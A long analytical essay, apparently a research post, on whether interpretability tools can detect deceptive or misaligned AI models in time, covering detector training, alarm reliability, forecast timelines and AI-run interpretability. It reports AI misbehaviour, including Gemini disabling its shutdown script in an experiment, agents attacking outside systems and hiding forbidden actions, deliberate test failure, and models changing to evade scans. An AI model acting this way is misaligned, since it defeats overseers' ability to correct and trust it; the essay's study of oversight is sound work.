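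In a reply to the post, one reader objected that insisting on a perfect method was getting in the way of a good one, since tools can already sometimes detect that a model believes one thing and says another. The reader suggested that if researchers can find how a model represents the facts it believes, they can compare those facts with what it says. This would catch intentional lies, including every strategic deception, so researchers wouldn't need to find deception itself.

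Smith doubted the first step, because a model may well have a readable representation of Paris being in France without having one for "this safeguard is adequate", which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. Smith also wasn't sure that catching lies would catch all deception, because a model might say what its listener wants to hear without keeping track of whether it is true. True statements can also mislead. But Smith conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples of some bad behaviour may not need a theory connecting the two levels. Whoever labels the examples still has to decide what counts as lying, which brings back the problem of finding reliable examples.

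The same words can be deceptive from one model and innocent from another. *Misalignment classifiers* gives the example of two agents that fail a test of dangerous abilities, one by mistake and one on purpose. This is a reason to examine each agent's internals or its behavior in other situations. Thormann (2026), in *Defining strategic deception*, describes a family of theories in which a system's beliefs are whichever ones best explain the observations of it. In one version, those observations can include its internal computation. On that view, readings of a model's internals, its actions and its responses to changed circumstances could together make deception the best explanation of what it did, even if nobody found an internal variable for deception.

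Finding one form of deception inside a model would be enough to accuse it, but if deception can take more than one form, not finding a particular one is little evidence that the model is honest.

### Fixing the flaw or losing the signal

Amodei describes a cycle of scanning a model, treating any flaw, and scanning again. The usual treatment is more training. If a developer trains the model until the scan is clean, the flaw may be gone, or it may have changed into something the scan doesn't detect. The scan results would be the same in both cases, which is why Amodei warned against training production models on them.

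*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a numerical example to compare training against a detector with using it to reject models. In the example, a developer has a list of training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains against the test, training will probably produce that small change, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead discards each model that fails and tries another method, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass for every 100 tested, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

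This depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. Readers pointed out that they may well not, because alignment could turn out to be easy, in which case many methods work, or hard, in which case almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will always get one, and the chance that it is aligned is still 10%. A long run of failures before the pass is then itself evidence that the model is misaligned. MacDermott also accepts that rejecting models that fail helps little when alignment is rare and the test is weak. If a model has a 1% chance of being aligned before the test, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises that chance to about 2%.

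Some researchers question so sharp a line between training and testing. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that ordinary training already rewards many things loosely related to alignment, so developers have to choose which signals to train on and which to keep for testing. Goodfire wants to go much further and use interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. Some safety researchers call any use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda finds this odd, because several safety groups have studied it. Nanda thinks it would be a mistake not to find out whether it helps, but doesn't know whether using it on frontier models would be good overall.

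Research of this kind is compatible with Amodei's caution, which concerns production models. But the research is hard to judge, because when an alarm stops after training, researchers need another way to tell whether the flaw is still there. If they had a reliable one, they would depend less on the alarm.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by fixing the cause of the flaw. Readings helped Anthropic find the badly translated training examples that probably made Claude Opus 4.6 answer in the wrong language. A developer can correct such examples without training on the reading, which leaves the scan independent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour as one of the team's main aims. Fixing the cause works only if there is one to find, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training for the conduct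 of Mythos 5.

### An alarm that nobody can confirm

A developer that can't fix the model could retrain it from an earlier stage, restrict its use, withhold it or release it anyway. All but the last take time and money, and in the example above the alarm is about as likely to be false as true. Smith and colleagues write that a detector must be shown to give a useful signal before anyone takes costly action on its results, such as pausing deployment.

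Redwood Research, a safety organisation, doubts that even a well-supported detector would be enough to prompt strong action. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will take such action only on evidence that rests at least partly on behaviour they can understand. Suppose a tool reports that an action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but even after an explanation nobody can see how the action would lead to them. Redwood expects the people in charge not to act.

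The record so far fits this prediction about people. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down partly because of how OpenAI's agents behaved, not because of a reading of a model's internals. Anthropic's investigators trusted what Mythos 5 wrote more than readings of its activations. Some people who read Redwood's essay took it as a challenge to explain such readings better. That may help, but it is hard for people to become familiar with a method in the weeks before a release.

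Redwood still sees uses for an alarm. It could direct researchers to a prompt on which the model does something plainly wrong, or support one explanation of bad behaviour over another. Staff who believe the alarm could tighten their precautions where that takes little effort. It could also trigger a commitment the developer had already made, perhaps even a legally binding contract.

Extending the example past the alarm shows why such a commitment is valuable. Suppose researchers search for behavioural evidence after every alarm, and find it for 60% of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones. A confirmed alarm is then right about 97% of the time, and few developers could ignore it. About 65 models are left with unconfirmed alarms, and 18 of them are flawed. Each of the 65 therefore has a 28% chance of a serious hidden flaw, more than five times the chance before the scan, but the reading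 is the only evidence researchers can show a sceptical executive.

If the developer releases those models, a scan that catches 90% of flawed models has kept only 27 of the 50, or 54%, from release. A developer that had promised to hold back every model that set off an alarm would have stopped 45, along with about 48 sound models.

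## Whether the tools will be ready before they are needed

A safety plan that relies on interpretability depends on the tools being ready before they are needed. They are ready when they are good enough for a developer to rely on them in deciding whether to release a model. The need arises once models are so dangerous, and so capable of hiding it, that no developer can justify releasing one without such tools. If that happens before the tools are ready, the developer has to wait or release models it can't vouch for.

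When the tools are ready and when they are needed both depend on the purpose. Researchers may learn to detect when a model suspects a test without saying so years before they can rule out hidden goals. The need also grows gradually, and for some purposes it is already here. Lindsey writes that safety work on today's models requires interpretability, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People have so far contained the damage from misbehaving models, but developers will need much more reliable tools once a single failure could be irreversible. They may need those tools before any public release, because they use new models internally first, including to help build the next ones.

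If the tools are needed later, researchers will have more time to build them, but the models they have to interpret will probably be more complex by then. A tool that works on the models of 2027 may fail on those of 2031.

### What a delay is worth

Amodei bet in April 2025 that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. To turn this into numbers, suppose that the ready date is certain to fall between April 2030 and April 2035 and is equally likely to fall in any month of that period. Within it, the chance that the tools are ready by time t is

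P(ready by t) = (t − April 2030) / 5 years

The chance is zero before April 2030 and 100% after April 2035. The table shows what happens if developers delay the date the tools are needed by two years while interpretability research continues at the same speed.

| Need date without a delay | Chance the tools are ready | Chance after a two-year delay | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
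| April 2029 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| April 2031 | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| April 2034 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| April 2036 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A two-year delay could raise the chance that the tools are ready in time by as much as 40 percentage points or not at all, depending on when they are needed. If they are needed in April 2027, the delay ends a year before they have any chance of being ready, and even odds would require a delay of five and a half years. If they are needed after April 2035, they will be ready without a delay. Someone who thinks April 2027 and April 2031 are equally likely should expect the two-year delay to raise the chance from 10% to 30%, with all of the gain coming from the 2031 case.

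The zeros come from reading the forecast literally, but Amodei did not say that a reliable scan was impossible before 2030. The calculation also assumes that a slowdown affects only the models. If interpretability researchers also had to wait longer for stronger AI assistants, two years of delay would produce less than two years of the progress Amodei had in mind.

### When the need might arrive

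The main forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect, not when interpretability tools will be needed. How close those two dates are is a separate judgment.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that the second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. Interpretability tools will probably be needed closer to the first milestone, because a company that hands its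 research over to AI is also trusting it to design its successors.

These forecasts rest largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

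METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

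The forecasts have moved a lot. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November the group expected one in 2027. A median that moves by a year in three months is a poor basis for a schedule, and the group has erred in both directions.

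Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra also reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

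In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that had attacked outside systems that summer, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He was describing what such a swarm could do, and a developer would prevent the takeover by fixing the misalignment first. Still, his warning implies a serious need for the tools between March and September 2027, at least two and a half years before the earliest date he forecasts they will be ready. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

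Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about a feedback loop in which AI makes AI research more efficient without needing more chips or much more real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks the loop will probably run far enough to produce superintelligence within a few years, while Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it much credence.

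The tools could be needed well before 2040, because a model could deceive its developers and do enormous damage long before AI can do every job. Erdil also puts about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. If Amodei's forecast is read literally, the tools have no chance of being ready by then. Even on Erdil's numbers, a plan that depends on interpretability therefore has roughly a one in five chance of failing for lack of time. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%, would have to conclude that the plan will probably fail.

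In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI will transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. Their argument includes no date for when AI will reach any level of ability. It implies that interpretability tools will not be needed until late for harms that require wide adoption, such as a hospital system's dependence on a flawed model. It is less reassuring about a model that breaks out of its developer's own network, since the developer will already have adopted the model.

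They also want a broad range of defences, in which alignment is only one part and society's resilience is central. Resilience can push back the date when interpretability tools are needed without slowing AI. If hospitals and banks can recover from a cyberattack within hours, a model has to be more capable before its release becomes unacceptable.

### Having AI do the research

AI that speeds up capabilities research will make interpretability tools necessary sooner, but it might also help researchers build them faster. This will help the tools arrive in time only if AI speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up capabilities.

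Suppose that without any help from AI, models would reach the need date in four years and the tools would be ready in six. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, these become two years and three. The tools are now one year late instead of two, but they are still late. Write n for the years until the need and r for the years until the tools are ready, both at the old pace, and write c and i for the factors by which AI speeds up capabilities and interpretability. The tools arrive first only if

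r / i < n / c, or equivalently i / c > r / n

Here r / n is 1.5, so if AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, it has to more than triple the pace of interpretability research for the tools to be ready before they are needed.

How large i can be depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do. If people do a share h of it at their old speed and AI does the rest s times faster, then

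i = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If people do only 10% of the work and AI does the other 90% ten times faster, interpretability research speeds up about 5.3 times, which is more than enough for the tools to be ready in time. If people have to check the results themselves and checking takes up 40% of the work, the same AI speeds up the research only 2.2 times. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise that above 2.5, so the tools would still arrive late.

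Capabilities research has its own bottlenecks, though according to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. It is also easier to automate than interpretability, because a change that improves a model usually raises its score, while interpretability has no score for whether an explanation has left out something important.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents do one small part of interpretability research. In each of 20 tasks, an agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find which of a sparse autoencoder's 131,072 features best represents it. The agents wrote their own test passages and looked at which features were active. They had to avoid near misses, such as a feature for English text about Portuguese. The researchers scored the chosen feature on how strongly it activated, how well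 it separated the concept from similar texts, and whether steering with it brought the concept into the model's writing.

The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. The best agents came close to the experts at separating the concept from other texts (92.9 against 98.9) but did much worse at steering (31.5 against 57.8). They were better at finding features that correlated with a concept than features that changed the model's behavior. They also often misread their own measurements, which is a serious weakness in an unsupervised researcher.

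Newer models have since come out and would probably do better, because the agents' scores mostly rose with their general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8). This should help research go faster, but it also means that the agents best at interpretability tend to be the models that most need checking. A developer could give the job to an older model it trusts more, though that model would be somewhat less skilled.

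More ambitious systems already run whole studies. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a set of agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.7, that propose hypotheses, run experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods and verify the evidence, with or without human guidance. Because the same model runs the experiments and checks the results, the checks may miss errors that the model is prone to make. A model trying to hide something about itself or its successors would also have opportunities to do so in both roles.

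Checking such work from outside is difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that agents' findings can vary a lot between runs and often have no known correct answer to compare with. Human experts' analyses are expensive and can be subjective, and an agent that matches them may only have memorised published results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also lists expensive verification as an open problem, along with explanations that reflect correlation and break easily. So h in the formula may stay high even as agents become much faster.

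The tools may also help agents less than expected. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles, give interpretability agents no clear gains, which is consistent with the tools' poor results in AuditBench. If so, using more agents would increase the number of investigations without making each one much better at catching a dangerous model.

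One reason for more hope is that much of interpretability consists of experiments that need few resources, on a system that researchers can stop, copy and change at will. Agents can run these experiments in huge numbers. Cammarata, for example, wants researchers to test their explanations with experiments "at agentic scale". Researchers can also score some of this work automatically. An agent can predict what will happen when it suppresses a neuron and then suppress it, or look for flaws that someone else has planted. If the hardest remaining problems are of this kind, people would have less to check and i could be large.

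Those automatic scores are most useful for building detectors and least useful for showing that a model contains nothing dangerous. AI is therefore more likely to speed up the development of several good warning systems than the development of methods for ruling out hidden goals, and a plan that depends on interpretability may need those methods.

### Slowing the models down

Developers can also change the ratio i / c by slowing capabilities research. Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The rule as Amodei describes it would not stop them from using the new model for interpretability, so safety researchers would have better AI assistants than capabilities researchers during that period.

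Such a rule would only slightly delay the date when the tools are needed. Lifland estimates that if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

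The two-date model spreads the ready date over five years. A five-month delay is one twelfth of that period, so it adds at most about 8 percentage points, and it adds nothing if the need comes in 2027.

These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and Lifland thinks even that would be far too little. The AI Futures Project does not think people are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and it finds the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research vague. The group wants many years of slowdown, much longer than the United States' lead over China, so it thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

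The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. It would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

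Part of this disagreement is about how good the evidence has to be. The AI Futures Project wants high confidence about systems far more capable than people. A year or two might well be enough to improve monitoring of models like today's, but far too short to learn how to verify a superintelligence.

Amodei's best reply is that a year of research now yields more than it used to. He thought the models of 2023, when people first proposed a pause, were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. If that makes interpretability advance much faster than Amodei expected in 2025, the tools will be ready sooner, and a short delay could be enough to have them in time. Amodei has not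 published a new interpretability forecast that would show whether this has happened.

### When partial progress helps

The two-date model treats the tools as either ready or not, but defenders of interpretability, including Amodei, hold that every advance improves the odds.

How much an advance improves the odds depends on whether people can recover from a failure. Suppose developers are about to release ten models that would each cause a disaster, and a better tool raises the chance of catching each one from 50% to 80%. If the disasters are recoverable, the expected number falls from five to two, which is a large benefit. If any one of them would be irreversible, and the tool catches or misses each model independently, the chance that at least one gets through falls only from

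1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9% to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

With only one dangerous model, the same improvement cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. Partial progress therefore helps a great deal when failures are recoverable or dangerous models are rare, but much less when many developers keep releasing models that could each do permanent harm.

The advance must also catch problems that other safeguards miss, without making the developer less careful. If a tool halves the chance of missing a flaw and the developer responds by releasing twice as many doubtful models, just as many flawed models reach the public.

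Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into partial progress. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has shifted from focusing mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counted from December 2026, that is June 2028 at the latest. Some of this work could be in use even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. The scan Amodei described in 2025 would still be at least two years away then, based on the dates he gave.

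## Strategies that use interpretability without depending on it

A developer can use whatever interpretability offers and base its release decisions mainly on other evidence, even if nobody can say when the tools will be ready. Two leading interpretability teams now put more of their effort into research that suits this approach. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later.

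Both moved from ambitious interpretability towards pragmatic interpretability, which accepts partial understanding if that solves a particular safety problem. Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability are research aims, whereas dependence on interpretability is a property of a plan for releasing models. A company could fund ambitious research for decades without making any release depend on it, and it could depend on a modest tool if its main safety test would not work without it.

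### What each aim has to assume

A developer who wants interpretability only as an extra safeguard needs just a weaker version of each of the six premises behind an interpretability-dependent plan.

| Premise | Ambitious aim, with release depending on it | Pragmatic aim, as one layer among several |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box methods fall short | They can't show that a model is safe | They miss some problems |
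| Networks have understandable parts | Nearly everything that could matter breaks down into such parts | Some dangerous states leave a readable trace |
| Researchers can read enough | They can rule out hidden goals at a bearable cost | They can read what bears on one problem |
| People can trust the readings | A clean reading is good evidence of safety | An alarming reading is worth following up |
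| The tools arrive in time | They mature before developers need them | Some of them work on current models |
| Developers act on the findings | They hold back any model without a clean reading | They investigate alarms |

Someone who is 80% confident in each of the six strong premises, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all six hold at about 26%. If the same person is 95% confident in each weak premise, the chance rises to about 74% (0.95⁶). Both confidence levels are invented, but the weak premises must be at least as likely as the strong ones. They would also establish much less. If they all hold, the developer catches some problems it would otherwise have missed but still can't rule out a hidden goal.

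### Google DeepMind's move to measurable tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team gives two reasons for changing course. First, AI had progressed quickly, and problems safety researchers used to imagine were now appearing in real models. Second, the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach.

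The leading example of such a strategy is Anthropic's use of steering to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, which raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple subtraction at finding directions for steering, although researchers had spent years on them partly in the hope of finding cleaner ones.

Nanda and colleagues now think they measured the wrong thing in their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. They lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody could say how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful for safety.

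The team learned more from a prediction that failed. If a sparse autoencoder finds a network's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of its features should work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and doubts it could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

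The team now chooses a "North Star", a goal that would directly help advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that researchers can measure on current models. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to catch deceptive models and the proxy is a lie-detection benchmark, a detector that only recognises a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well but miss any deception planned more carefully. Nanda and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the proxy without getting closer to the goal.

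Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. When the time for exploration ends, researchers should use what they found to do something measurable. If they can't, they should extend the exploration at most once. The team expects a stronger justification for work on toy networks, very small language models and models with planted flaws, because findings about them may not carry over to frontier models.

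The team tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems at a computer terminal. It learned that it would be shut down when it requested the next problem, before it had finished them all. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even when explicitly asked in the prompt to allow the shutdown.

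The researchers read Gemini's visible reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more, since it couldn't finish the problems if it was shut down. Its resistance had looked like self-protection, but it always complied when they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority. Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the resistance also vanished when they told Gemini that another model would finish the task. Gemini even allowed the shutdown when they said they would delete it and replace it with a better model.

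The researchers had planned to use more elaborate methods if these simpler ones failed, but never needed them. Nanda called this slightly embarrassing for interpretability. He and his colleagues accept that their programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they don't much mind what people call it because they mainly want advanced AI to go well. But someone deciding how far to rely on model internals should count the Gemini result in favour of black-box methods, even though an interpretability team produced it.

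Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that the older aim of ambitious reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment. They think some of the field should keep pursuing it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. Their argument is about where additional researchers should work. They expect the field to do too much curiosity-driven science even without encouragement, because many researchers find it more appealing.

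Wiblin describes Nanda's view of interpretability as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Suppose one research programme has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 80%, and another has an 80% chance of cutting it by 5%. Each cuts the risk by 4% on average, so a funder could reasonably support either. A developer who has to release a model next year would much prefer the second, unless a 5% cut is too small to affect the decision.

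### Anthropic's move to present-day safety work

Anthropic's team was more clearly committed to full understanding than DeepMind's, and stayed committed longer. Its main programme was to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together to produce behaviour. In the 3 December 2026 update, Lindsey says the shift came partly because Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour after it happens, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

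This need comes partly from the decline of black-box monitoring, which has led the team to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. It also comes from the run of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they need to explain the answer in terms the public can follow.

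Finding such incidents is separate from explaining them, and so far it has relied on reading records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access. That search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

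Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take far too much compute to run over hundreds of millions of transcripts. It makes sense to use black-box searches, which need less compute, to find suspicious episodes and white-box methods to help explain them. White-box methods helped only modestly in these investigations, since black-box experiments produced most of the firm conclusions.

Anthropic has kept some of its basic research. The update still lists work on how models think and how they generalise from their training, and Lindsey writes that the team has started describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Such a study might describe a whole plan or a character trait without first identifying every feature involved. The team also still builds tools that aren't tied to one safety task, such as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens.

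The two teams are pragmatic in different ways. By Nanda and colleagues' account, Lindsey's group was already doing practical safety work in 2025. Its researchers would start with an odd behaviour or an interesting question and try features, probes and steering until they understood it. Lindsey found measurable tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers usually want a task in mind earlier. Nanda and colleagues regard Lindsey's group as unusually successful at exploratory work and think it has good reasons to relax their rules, though they doubt that most researchers do.

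### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which compares understanding a network to debugging a program. A programmer can print one value each time the program runs, but each run gives only a little information, and the picture that builds up can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state as it runs, so the programmer may notice a wrong assumption they would never have thought to test. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when outward behaviour can't show which of two explanations is right, such as whether a model is scheming or not. This would help with the model that warned about security flaws only during tests, because tracing its connections could reveal a condition nobody had suspected.

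Gao's other main argument is that future AI will probably differ a lot from current models, so researchers should look for knowledge that carries over. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will stop working. Nanda and colleagues expect that, if powerful AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance which findings will transfer. Their position therefore relies on short timelines, and they concede that foundational science looks better to someone who expects a very different kind of AI.

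Full understanding of a model is hard to define. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Taking one question at a time and learning only the relevant detail does not remove the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which brings back all the detail. Aiming for well-supported answers is realistic, but much closer to pragmatic interpretability.

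Even well-supported answers are hard to get. When researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes make up for it, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that the component did nothing. Some attention components also make the model's final answer less likely, so adding up only the parts that support that answer can mislead.

In his reply to DeepMind's announcement, Richard Ngo argues that reasoning about usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, an objection similar to one he had made to Segerie. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, and considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. More broadly, he worries that much of AI safety research now aims at small reductions in risk, and that younger researchers may give up on understanding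 intelligence without knowing what they have given up.

Other readers answered that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people sincerely think such steps can greatly reduce the risk. One pointed out that curiosity also helped produce the AI systems now causing concern. Ngo disputes this, arguing that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set this goal aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve legible measures of performance.

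Newton and Darwin are also a selected sample, since people remember the curious researchers whose ideas changed the world and forget those whose ideas led nowhere. Their examples show that a discovery can matter enormously without a plan for its use, but not how often undirected research leads to such a discovery. Progress on the aim itself would be better evidence for ambition, and Cammarata's work on neurons is a candidate if it holds up.

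### Understanding and winning on a metric

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, criticizes the pragmatic approach from the opposite direction. It distinguishes two ways to judge research, by whether researchers have learned something real about a model and by whether a chosen safety metric has improved. Pragmatic researchers who study internals do extra work, but have to compete on the safety metric with black-box methods that avoid that work. Their projects survive if they beat those methods, regardless of what they teach anyone about the model. The post warns that people eventually stop asking whether they have learned anything real about the model.

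The post's main example is the NLA, which could fail in two ways, according to the post. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so the description doesn't explain the mechanism. The description may also be partly guesswork, which a developer could mistake for a reading of the model's thoughts.

The first point is right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both limitations. But the post is too pessimistic about practical use. NLAs helped agents in the game with the fictional Oxford study. Not every description has to be true for NLAs to help, because an agent can use a description as a clue and check it.

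Unlearning is a stronger example for the critique. A developer trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge and then tests it with questions about the subject. A lower score counts as an improvement on the safety measure. Shone and Dunlap tested open models that had supposedly unlearned material useful for cyberattacks. They found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped them see how.

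Nanda explains to Wiblin the difference between suppressing knowledge and deleting it, using an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. But the edit seems to have added a very strong association with Rome without deleting the one with Paris. If someone said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer "Rome". The difference matters for dangerous knowledge because someone with full control of a model can undo suppression more easily than they can reteach deleted knowledge.

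A researcher who looked only at the test score would have declared success. But Nanda and colleagues have an answer, which is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Someone who thinks a model has hidden its knowledge can predict that some small change will bring it back, and then try the change. The critique therefore applies more to poorly chosen measures than to measurement in general.

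The complaint about black-box baselines is also partly right, because a developer will use several tools, and comparing single tools doesn't show what each adds to the others. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, so a developer with plenty of labelled examples would pick a classifier. But the neurons generally did better than keyword search without needing labels or further training, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. To judge them fairly, researchers should compare a full set of black-box methods with the same set plus the neurons, and count the additional problems found.

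### How much a second layer catches

Nanda, who doubts that interpretability will ever be highly reliable, defends this kind of combination to Wiblin using the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help if other techniques cover what is missed. Nanda wants a portfolio of methods and expects none of them to solve the problem alone.

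How much protection the second slice gives depends on where its holes are. Suppose black-box methods catch 70% of problems and white-box methods catch 60%. Write b for the share that black-box methods catch, and m for the share of their misses that white-box methods catch. The share that gets past both is

(1 − b)(1 − m)

If the two kinds of method fail independently, m is also 60%, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of problems get through. If white-box methods catch only 30% of what the others miss, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% get through. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 problems, of which white-box methods catch 600 in every row.

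| How the failures are related | White-box catches among the 700 found by black-box methods | White-box catches among the 300 missed | Problems missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box methods catch everything the others miss | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Independent | 420 | 180 | 120 |
| Partly shared | 510 | 90 | 210 |
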